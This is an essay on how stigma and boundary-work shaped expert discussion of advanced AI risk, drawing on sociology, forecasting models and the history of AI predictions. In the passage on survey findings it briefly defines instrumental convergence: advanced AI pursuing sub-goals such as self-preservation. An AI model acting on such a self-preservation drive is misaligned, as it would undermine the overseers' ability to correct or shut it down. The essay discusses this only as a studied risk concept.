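# Stigma and boundary-work in expert discussion of advanced AI risk

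## Boundary-work, stigma and the dispute over advanced AI

Scientists who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines will match or exceed human intelligence, and about how dangerous such machines would be. They have also disagreed about whether these questions belong in serious science at all. Many people in the field say that for decades, researchers who spoke publicly about human-level AI or its dangers risked looking like cranks. If they are right, the field's public statements may have poorly reflected what its members believed, and its forecasts may have been worse as a result. Two ideas from sociology help to examine this claim: boundary-work, the ways scientists distinguish science from what they call non-science, and stigma, a mark that lowers a person's standing because of a view or association, whatever the merits of the view.

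### What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. People also differ over the time frame and over whether "doom" means only extinction or also includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both answer 10% may have different events in mind.

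The meaning of AGI is also unsettled. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides this into ten abilities taken from the testing of human intelligence, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, uses the term for AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Most well-educated adults would not meet that standard, so the forecast "AGI is far away" means something different under each definition.

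Some researchers would rather drop the concept of AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions modelled on people, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term's vagueness worsens existing weaknesses in AI research because readers cannot tell what a study claims. A scientist convinced by these arguments has a reason to avoid talking about AGI that is unrelated to fear of ridicule.

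The evidence does not settle how dangerous advanced AI is, so experts rely on background assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records growing capabilities that could undermine human control, but finds too little evidence to determine whether they would scale into an actual loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 experiment with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually without special knowledge of the subject). After eight weeks of reading and argument, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all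 economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Field found a related split between experts who picture AI as a controllable tool and those who picture an uncontrollable agent. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of opinions aired on the Lex Fridman podcast, traces the dispute over existential risk to differing premises about cause and effect.

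### How scientists draw the borders of science

Disagreement of this sort is common in science, but the claim that one side was long treated as unacceptable is more unusual.

Philosophers had long looked for a property that separates science from non-science. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, under which a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. By the early 1980s, some scholars had concluded that the search was hopeless. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) pointed out that people routinely make the distinction in practice. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn asked how scientists draw the borders of science and what they gain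 by drawing them where they do, rather than what science is. He called this activity boundary-work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science, its methods or its practitioners to build a social boundary that excludes some other intellectual activity.

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more money and more teaching for science. Tyndall's first rivals were the churches, which held power over education and still claimed authority over natural events; when plague struck British cattle in 1865 and cholera broke out in 1866, the state's response included days of national prayer. Against religion, he presented science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion. He also competed with engineers, since many Britons believed that practical men had built the steam engine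 and the telegraph without scientists' help. Against them, he presented science as theoretical, indifferent to profit and valuable in the way that Homer's *Iliad* is valuable. Gieryn did not think Tyndall dishonest, because science has both sets of qualities and Tyndall chose the description that suited the opponent.

In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, the anatomists' rivals, the phrenologists, also claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that bumps on the skull reveal the organ's size. The anatomists objected that George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, had religious and political ambitions, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public rather than to experts. Some of the criticism was scientific. Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men, but the philosopher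 William Hamilton ran experiments and found it larger in women. Combe responded by calling phrenology an "estimative" science and did not abandon it.

Hamilton also challenged Combe to "produce a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts could not judge fairly, since most had already declared their contempt for it. Hamilton took the anatomists' silence as evidence against phrenology, while Combe attributed it to phrenology's bad name. The same ambiguity recurs in the dispute over AI. The anatomists won, and Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of Logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to let Combe form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later absorbed some of phrenology's ideas without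 accepting Combe as one of them.

Gieryn's third case dates from 1982, when officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using published American research to strengthen its military. In August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences argued in a report the next month that the government should not restrict university research because it is basic research, which produces knowledge about nature rather than instructions for building hardware. The panel also hinted that Washington was underfunding this research and argued that American technological leadership depends on it, which blurred the distinction between basic and applied science that the panel had used to oppose restrictions.

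Gieryn drew three aims from these episodes. Tyndall sought expansion, which means taking authority over ground that another profession claims. The anatomists sought what Gieryn called monopolization, and they pursued it through expulsion, which means defining rivals inside the field as outsiders. Labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur" serve that purpose. The Academy's panel sought to protect the autonomy of science by blaming harmful uses on people outside it. Gieryn added that the same rhetoric no doubt works between specialties within a science. Expulsion best fits the case of AI researchers whose colleagues thought talk of AGI was unscientific. Protection of autonomy may also matter, because a field that fears regulation has a motive to treat catastrophe as science fiction and to blame other harms on misuse.

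Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), shifted the focus from scientists to their audiences. It argues that credibility is settled "downstream" from the laboratory, when people in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms decide whom to believe. They rely on cultural maps that separate science from pseudoscience, ideology, faith and nonsense. Congress drew such a map when it distinguished natural from social science, and the mass media and politicians helped draw one for cold fusion. Gieryn found no stable criterion for drawing these maps. For AI, this means that researchers' own remarks are only part of the record, because reporters, legislators and company boards also decide what counts as a serious worry.

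Boundary-work is not in itself a fault, because every field has limited money, posts and journal pages and must turn away most of what comes to it. The anatomists who rejected phrenology had self-interested motives, but they were also right that it was bad science. People who worry about AI draw boundaries too. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems belongs to AI safety, then gives evidence that members of the AI safety community often treat some of this research as marginal or outside the field. The fact that AI researchers once kept AGI outside respectable science is therefore very weak evidence that they were mistaken. Judging whether they were requires examining the reasons they had at the time and how the forecasts turned out.

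### Stigma, and how it differs from criticism

Boundary-work explains what a profession gains from drawing a boundary, but not why a researcher who privately disagrees with that boundary would keep quiet. In *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1963) described a stigma as a "deeply discrediting" attribute that makes other people see its bearer as tainted and discount them. An attribute that discredits one kind of person may be perfectly normal in another, and Goffman quoted a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library. Similarly, speculation about thinking machines that does a novelist no harm might do a professor of computer science considerable harm. A stigma does not have to be visible on the body, and Goffman's list of blemishes of character includes "treacherous and rigid beliefs" and radical political behaviour.

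Goffman also distinguished the discredited, whose stigma others already know about, from the discreditable, whose stigma others have yet to discover. A researcher who has never voiced an unpopular view about AI belongs to the second group and can avoid the consequences by controlling what colleagues learn. Such people leave no trace in the published record, so it cannot be used to count them. Goffman also observed that stigma spreads to spouses, friends and children, which he called courtesy stigma, and that people avoid or end relationships for that reason. In a research field, it would spread to supervisors, co-authors and workshop hosts.

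Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, gave a stricter definition, under which stigma exists when people with power label a difference, link it to a negative stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and cause those they label to lose status and face discrimination. In their example, patients at a psychiatric clinic call certain staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. The staff are still not a stigmatised group, because the patients lack the power to do them serious harm.

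The condition about power is useful for AI, where, as Field notes, each camp has a derogatory name for the other, "doomer" and "accelerationist". By Link and Phelan's standard, neither word is a stigma unless the people using it can affect someone's hiring, funding or publication. That power varies from place to place. Calling someone a "doomer" might end a conversation in one laboratory and be a harmless joke in another. A junior employee of an AI safety organisation who thinks the risks are exaggerated could have as much to lose by saying so as a worried student in a sceptical department.

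Stigma can also change people's behavior without anyone acting against them. Link and Phelan report that people who have been hospitalized for mental illness often expect rejection and may avoid threatening contacts altogether, even where nobody present has treated them badly. A doctoral student could likewise drop a topic because of a guess, possibly wrong, about what a hiring committee would think. This makes stigma hard to document. It also makes stigma too easy to use as an explanation, since a lack of recorded punishments fits the theory as well as a long list of them would.

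Criticism answers a claim, while stigma lowers the standing of the person who makes it, so criticism should weaken when the argument improves but stigma need not. A 1987 experiment by Link and colleagues shows how one might isolate the effect of a label. They described a person to respondents, telling a random half that the person was a former mental patient and the rest that the person was a former back-pain patient. Respondents who believed mental patients were dangerous rejected the person described as a former mental patient, but this belief made no difference when the person was described as a former back-pain patient. A comparable test in AI would give reviewers papers that were identical except for a mention of AGI or extinction. Outside experiments, criticism and stigma usually occur together, as in the Edinburgh dispute over phrenology, where Hamilton both measured cerebellums and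 asked about reputations.

### Three explanations of silence

If most AI researchers said little in public about AGI or its dangers, they may have sincerely disbelieved in them, thought them too remote to discuss, or feared the stigma. They may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as an employer who disliked the subject, funders who paid for different work, or a confidentiality agreement. These explanations predict different things about what researchers think privately, what they say under their own names, and what they answer anonymously.

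| Explanation | Private views | Named statements | Anonymous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere disbelief | Little concern | Dismissal, or silence from lack of interest | Much the same as named statements |
| Stigma | More concern than people voice | Silence or softened wording, above all from those with insecure careers | More concern than in named statements, whoever the employer |
| Other incentives | May differ from public statements in either direction | In line with the interests of employer or funder; may change with the job | Differ from named statements mainly where employer or funder has a stake |

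A gap between anonymous and named answers would suggest that sincere disbelief is not the whole explanation, but it would not show whether stigma or another incentive was responsible. Changes in people's circumstances can help distinguish these causes. If people speak up on leaving a company, the employer was probably the obstacle. If tenured professors with no company ties speak up soon after a famous colleague does, stigma is a more likely explanation, unless new evidence appeared at the same time and changed their minds. Incentives can also lead people to either understate or overstate the danger. A company may play down danger to avoid regulation or talk up the power of its product to attract investors, and a safety researcher's grant may depend on the danger being real. Where sceptics are the ones under pressure, the pattern in the stigma row of the table is reversed, with more doubt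 expressed in private than in public.

The explanations can also reinforce each other. If a topic has a bad name, researchers may never read about it, and their disbelief will then be sincere. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Stigma might have kept them from the literature, but people who think a problem is unreal also have little reason to study it, and the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so the percentages may not hold for the wider field. The answers do show that disbelief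 can be partial, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and at least some of them must also have thought AGI too far away to worry about.

The scepticism of one group in the Forecasting Research Institute experiment is harder to explain by ignorance or by fear for a career in AI. Most of these sceptics were generalist forecasters from outside the field, and they could summarise the other side's arguments well. They spent a median of 80 hours on the experiment, and their estimates of the risk hardly changed. The organisers had recruited them for their scepticism, so the experiment doesn't show how common such views are among AI researchers, but people can evidently keep a very low p(doom) after long exposure to the case for a high one.

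## Theory: how fear of ridicule could distort a field's forecasts

Fear of ridicule could distort a field's forecasts in two ways. Researchers might keep well-founded views private, so that published forecasts misrepresent what the field believes. Or they might avoid a topic altogether, so that even their private views rest on little evidence. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have described several mechanisms that would produce one of these effects. Most of these mechanisms would also affect sceptics where worry is the respectable view.

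### Pluralistic ignorance and the fire alarm

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt a norm but each takes the others' silence for agreement. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. They also tested eight groups of three real participants, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each member of a trio had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, about 98% of trios would have reported it (1 − 0.25³).

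The students may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look frightened. They may also have seen that their neighbours were calm and sincerely concluded that there was no fire, which is the explanation Latané and Darley favoured. Students who stayed put said they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. The difference between the two explanations matters for AI because researchers who hide their worries may admit them in an anonymous survey, but those whose worries have faded in the company of calm colleagues will have none to report.

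Real emergencies may also go better than the smoke experiment suggests. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied CCTV footage of public conflicts in three countries and found that someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This could be true even if each bystander was more hesitant than a lone witness, because a larger crowd has more people who might act. A research field also has many members, and a few outspoken ones may be enough to get a warning heard.

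In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, applied the smoke experiment to AGI. He thought that fire alarms work mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard them, so people can leave without looking foolish. He argued that AGI will have no such alarm because each advance will be open to dispute. People can say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, as Yudkowsky himself concluded about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Experts who call AGI distant tend to say that they do not know how to build it, that their daily work is hard and that current systems still make stupid mistakes. Yudkowsky expected all of this to remain true until shortly before AGI arrives. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they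 flew.

Yudkowsky also proposed a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. The test is to imagine that everyone agreed on the odds of AGI arriving by some date and on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, their hesitation has more to do with other people's opinions than with the date. His argument weakens confident claims that AGI is far away, but it gives no reason to think AGI is near, because experts would find the problem just as hard whether AGI was near or far.

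Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of machine learning researchers, replied that even fires do not have alarms of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suggested that when people do obey an alarm, they often leave because it wakes them, because they cannot bear the noise, or because an authority such as a university expects them to.

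In Grace's account, concern usually grows gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person sniffs the air, a third gets up to look, and each step makes the group a little more or less worried. The first person to leave risks some reputation by implying there is a fire, which makes leaving easier for the next. Grace thought that worry about the ozone hole and recombinant DNA had spread this way, from a few scientists to many, without any single alarm. Evidence helps because worried people can cite it instead of relying on their own judgement alone. People can also deliberately try to create common knowledge, as AI company employees did with their joint statement of July 2026.

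Grace doubted that fear of looking frightened was the whole explanation. Leaving the room would feel awkward even if the reason were hundred-dollar bills falling past the window, so people may feel pressure not to stand out in any way. When people take sides on a topic, each side rewards its members for loyalty, and someone on the worried side may be embarrassed to seem too relaxed. Grace guessed that the pressure against seeming afraid is somewhat stronger overall. But the calm group may be right, in which case embarrassment usefully restrains people who would take burdensome precautions too readily.

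### Preference falsification and sudden change

A silence of this kind can also end abruptly. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) tried to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran attributed such surprises to preference falsification, in which people under social pressure publicly state views they don't hold.

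In his model each person has a private preference x between 0 (for the government) and 1 (for the opposition), and publicly declares a preference y. The person chooses y to maximise

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the reputational benefit of the declared position, which grows with the share of people who already support it in public. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the declared position moves away from the private one. The sum leaves out the person's own effect on who governs because it is negligible. Each person therefore has a tipping point, a level of visible support for the opposition at which joining it becomes worthwhile. People who privately favour the opposition more strongly have lower tipping points.

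An invented example shows how abruptly expressed opinion can shift. Ten researchers all privately worry about AI. One will say so whatever the others do. Two more need two colleagues to speak first, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. Only the first researcher speaks, so the field looks almost unanimously calm. Then one of the two who needed two colleagues gets tenure and now needs only one. That researcher speaks, which prompts the next, until all ten have spoken without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

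An observer who saw only the public statements might think that the evidence had converted nine people. Kuran warned that hindsight makes this mistake easy, because a revolution reveals so many grievances that almost any theory can explain it. Anonymous surveys from before and after the change would help observers avoid the mistake. If researchers had been hiding their views, their anonymous answers should change much less than their public statements, whereas persuasion should change both.

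Kuran's model fits science imperfectly because it treats private preferences as fixed, while scientists are supposed to learn from what their colleagues say. In later work he added that people who hide a preference usually also have to hide the knowledge behind it. A silent researcher's arguments then never reach the colleagues they might have persuaded. The pressure can also change direction. Kuran observed that new regimes repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution, because the new leaders remember how quickly the old regime lost its support. Researchers who had made warnings about AI respectable might likewise become hard on doubters, and published forecasts would then tend to overstate the risk.

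### Reputational herding

Forecasters may also stay close to their peers because being wrong alone hurts their reputation more than being wrong together. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled two managers who make investment decisions one after the other. Able managers receive useful information and less able ones receive noise, but neither the managers nor their employers know who is able. Able managers tend to receive the same information, so employers treat agreement as a sign of ability. The second manager therefore has a reason to copy the first even when their own information favours the opposite choice. If both are wrong, employers may blame bad luck.

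Made-up payoffs illustrate the pull toward consensus. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the consensus is wrong. Dissenting alone gains 3 points if the forecaster is right and loses 10 if not, while agreeing with everyone else gains 1 point if they are right and loses 2 if not. The expected value of dissent is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, and that of agreement is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8, so the forecaster does better by endorsing a consensus that he or she thinks is probably wrong.

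Some incentives push forecasters away from the consensus, however. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen first consider forecasters who want to seem well informed. If their audience takes the forecasts at face value, they shift them towards what everyone already believed. If the audience understands their motives, this bias disappears but the forecasts become less precise. When forecasters instead compete in a contest that only the most accurate can win, they exaggerate their differences from one another, because a correct forecast brings little reward if many others made it too.

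AI researchers face both kinds of incentive. A young academic who needs a hiring committee's approval has reason to stay near the consensus, while someone competing for readers or investors may gain by predicting a startling date. The problem is worse for long-range forecasts. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers eventually see how the investments turn out, but a researcher may retire before a forecast for 2060 can be checked. In the meantime, colleagues can judge it mainly by whether it sounds reasonable to them.

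### The reputation trap

Pluralistic ignorance, preference falsification and herding all concern what people say about the evidence they have, but stigma can also stop people from collecting evidence. In a 2015 essay on cold fusion, the philosopher Huw Price described a reputation trap, in which a topic is so discredited that looking into it damages a scientist's standing. Few scientists look, so little evidence accumulates, and others take the lack of evidence as proof that the topic deserved its bad name. An anonymous survey would then show no sign of pressure, because the respondents' disbelief would be sincere.

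A thin literature is weak evidence for this explanation, because a worthless topic would have one too, and so might a worthwhile topic that scientists neglect for reasons unrelated to stigma. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They suggested four reasons, and only one of them, the topic's association with science fiction, resembles stigma. They also thought that the problem was too large for any single researcher, that computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their work, and that researchers could explain most of the relevant work by reference to smaller safety problems. It would help to have people with no reputation at stake in the field investigate a shunned topic. If they search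 carefully and find nothing, stigma becomes a less convincing explanation for the missing evidence.

### What silence does to an average

How much silence distorts a forecast depends on who is silent. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 40 privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 40 at 5% and 20 at 30%. Their mean is (40 × 1 + 40 × 5 + 20 × 30) / 100 = 8.4%. The table gives the published figures if some of the experts keep quiet. The last two columns assume that 8.4% is the true chance.

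| Who keeps silent | Experts heard | Mean | Median | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 8.4% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of the 20 most worried | 85 | 4.6% | 5% | 0.0015 | 0.013 |
| 30 of the 40 least worried | 70 | 11.6% | 5% | 0.0010 | 0.005 |

The mean falls by almost half if the worried experts stay silent and rises by more than a third if the sceptics do. The median stays at 5% in either case, so a survey that reports only medians could miss both effects.

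The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is p, a forecaster who states q has an expected score that is worse by (p − q)² than that of a forecaster who states p. For p = 0.084 and q = 0.0459 (the unrounded 4.6%), the difference is about 0.0015. A forecaster who stated the true chance would expect a score of 0.077, so understating the risk by nearly half makes the expected score only about 2% worse.

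The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the extra expected loss is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), here about 0.013 nats (natural-log units). That is nearly 5% of the minimum expected loss of 0.288, a proportionally heavier penalty than under the Brier score. The difference between the rules grows as the risk gets smaller. Stating 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is a tenfold error, but it adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, against 0.014 nats on the logarithmic score. Stating 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, more than a hundred times as much.

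Differences this small are hard to detect. Suppose two forecasters answer many independent questions, each about an event with an 8.4% chance of happening, and one always says 8.4% while the other always says 4.6%. The expected gap between their average Brier scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 850 questions. With the logarithmic score, it would take about 700. An existential catastrophe could happen at most once, and it might leave nobody to score the forecasts. If it does not happen, the panel with the silent worriers gets a better Brier score (0.002) than the complete panel (0.007). The experts who said 1% would do better than either, with 0.0001, even though the true chance was 8.4%.

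A government could still lose a great deal from the error. If it were willing to pay a fixed amount for each percentage point of risk removed, the 4.6% figure would justify only 55% as much spending as the 8.4% figure. But this example assumes that the average private opinion is correct. If the true chance were 1%, the silence of worried experts would bring the published mean closer to the truth.

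### The case for gatekeeping

Fields that refuse to discuss certain ideas may be behaving sensibly. Most disreputable claims are wrong, and no field can investigate them all. Suppose that one in fifty is true. Investigating them all would take fifty investigations for each success, while dismissing them all unread would be right 98% of the time. Ridicule dismisses them with little effort, because it deters most people before anyone has to review their work. It can even make the remaining warnings more informative, because a researcher who risks a career to issue a warning probably believes it, while someone who risks nothing may only want attention.

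Attention to the wrong danger can also hurt people. Hall and colleagues (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that talk of catastrophe obscures existing conflicts over strained electricity grids, water, labour and surveillance, and that it favours the authority of industry insiders over democratic deliberation. If they are right, keeping such talk at the margins protects people whom current systems already harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes that such talk is what gives insiders their influence. It argues that technology executives probably dominate policy debates because they already had power and money, and that a wider range of possible risks strengthens the case for regulation now.

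Critch and Krueger feared that people would stop listening if too many concerns raised in the name of existential safety proved unreasonable. They listed this alarmism as one of four ways in which discussion of the risk could deteriorate. The other three were politicisation, secrecy and association with science fiction. Opinions could become tied to political loyalties, as they have on climate change. Researchers could come to regard some information as too dangerous to share, which would hinder joint work on safety and keep them silent for reasons unrelated to stigma. The resemblance to science fiction could lead people to dismiss serious planning. Grace saw some benefit in politicisation, because it gives worried people a side to join so that they are no longer alone, but expected it to make eventual agreement harder. Critch and Krueger recommended monitoring whether AI researchers feel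 comfortable expressing their views honestly to one another and to the public.

This justifies demanding good evidence more than it justifies stigma. A filter saves effort only if it stops bad claims more often than good ones. Ridicule of a whole topic stops both, and it may deter careful researchers most, since they have more reputation to lose than cranks.

The 98% success rate also counts every mistake equally. Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing heart attacks. Price's example of a failure to listen is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in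 100,000, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers who warned about the seals had spoken up clearly, and a launch schedule was at stake, so ridicule was at most part of the problem.

For AI, Price suggested a crude ceiling of about 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment ended with a median of 0.12%, 12,000 times that ceiling, although a risk that runs to 2100 is hardly comparable with the risk of a single flight. An obvious objection is that anyone could then stop any project by alleging a large enough disaster, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replied that decision-makers must rely on experts to judge which allegations are credible, and that the probabilities people had given for an AI disaster were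 far from tiny. That reply depends on experts stating accurate probabilities, which silence or exaggeration would distort.

### When early agreement locks in an error

A community can also settle on a mistake without anyone being afraid. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this with computer simulations in 2007 and 2010. His simulated scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is actually slightly better. In each round, they use the treatment they think is better, share their results with the colleagues they are in contact with, and revise their opinions.

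Early bad luck can do lasting damage. If the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 51%, there is about a 38% chance that the new one will succeed fewer than 50 times in its first 100 trials. If everyone sees those results and gives up on the new treatment, the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that communities in which each scientist heard from only a few others took longer to agree but were more often right, because some members kept testing the new treatment after others had abandoned it. Strong initial opinions helped for the same reason, but combining them with sparse contact could leave the community divided for too long.

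These results support tolerating a stubborn minority, whether its members are more or less worried than the rest of the field. They offer less support for encouraging candour, because in Zollman's simulations the communities that shared results most widely most often settled permanently on the wrong view.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tested how far Zollman's results depended on his assumptions. Limiting communication helped only in a narrow range of cases, where the community was small, each scientist gathered little data and the two treatments were almost equally good. When the problem was easier, well-connected communities were about as reliable as sparsely connected ones and reached agreement sooner. Evidence about advanced AI is scarce enough that the harder cases may be the relevant ones, but the comparison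 is loose because nobody can run repeated trials of an existential catastrophe, as Zollman's scientists can with a new treatment.

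## The published record before 2023: how AGI and its risks were placed outside serious science

### Early forecasts and the AI winters

The founders of AI openly predicted human-level machines, but the dates they gave were usually too early. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems that people apply their minds to. He also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "explosion" of progress once a machine could design a better machine. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

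Later writers have often made these forecasts sound bolder than they were. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Simon's much-quoted 1960 claim that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years appears alongside a discussion of the jobs that people would keep. The boldest quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, but 42% thought it was more than 50 years away. Most early AI papers gave no date, and optimists may have had more reason than sceptics to give one.

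The best-known sceptic of the time was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, who wrote the 1965 RAND Corporation report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and found that AI researchers hardly responded to them and often misrepresented them when they did. In an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) did criticize Dreyfus's reasoning, accusing him of "a budget of fallacies". Both sides were doing boundary-work. Dreyfus compared AI to a pseudoscience, and AI researchers defended their authority to judge their own field against a sceptic, which is close to what Gieryn called monopolization.

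AI researchers also knew that their standing was insecure. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". When critics said the field had crossed that border, he wrote, researchers responded with dignity, "folding the cloak of Science about us", but in private they were proud of their willingness to explore weird ideas. Because McDermott was an insider describing this gap between public and private attitudes at the time, his account is better evidence than a later recollection. But he didn't mention forecasts or dangers, so the passage cannot show that anyone was hiding a view about either.

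By then some funders had lost patience. In 1966 an advisory committee reported no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time. Historians now call such collapses AI winters, though they disagree about the first one. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, considered 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

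The histories Muehlhauser read agree that most AI researchers had become wary of bold predictions by the mid-1970s. A collection of 65 published forecasts contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The collection may omit others, because its compilers mostly gathered forecasts that were easy to find. The shortage of forecasts may also reflect what researchers had just learned about how hard the problem was, rather than stigma.

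They also had a financial reason for caution. In 1984, companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that imitate specialists' decisions in narrow fields. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 discussion at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society. McDermott opened it by imagining an "AI Winter" in which companies and governments pull out and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. He thought the field could prevent this "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

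Roger Schank of Yale recalled that ten years earlier a colleague had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he admitted that he had not. Yet he was more worried that researchers were leaving hard scientific problems to build products, and that expectations had become too low. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, urged the field to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position on public fears about lost jobs and surveillance. Nobody on the panel was trying to expel a rival, but McDermott's aim resembles Gieryn's protection of autonomy. He wanted researchers to promise less so that they would keep their funding, though here the threat came from the field's own claims.

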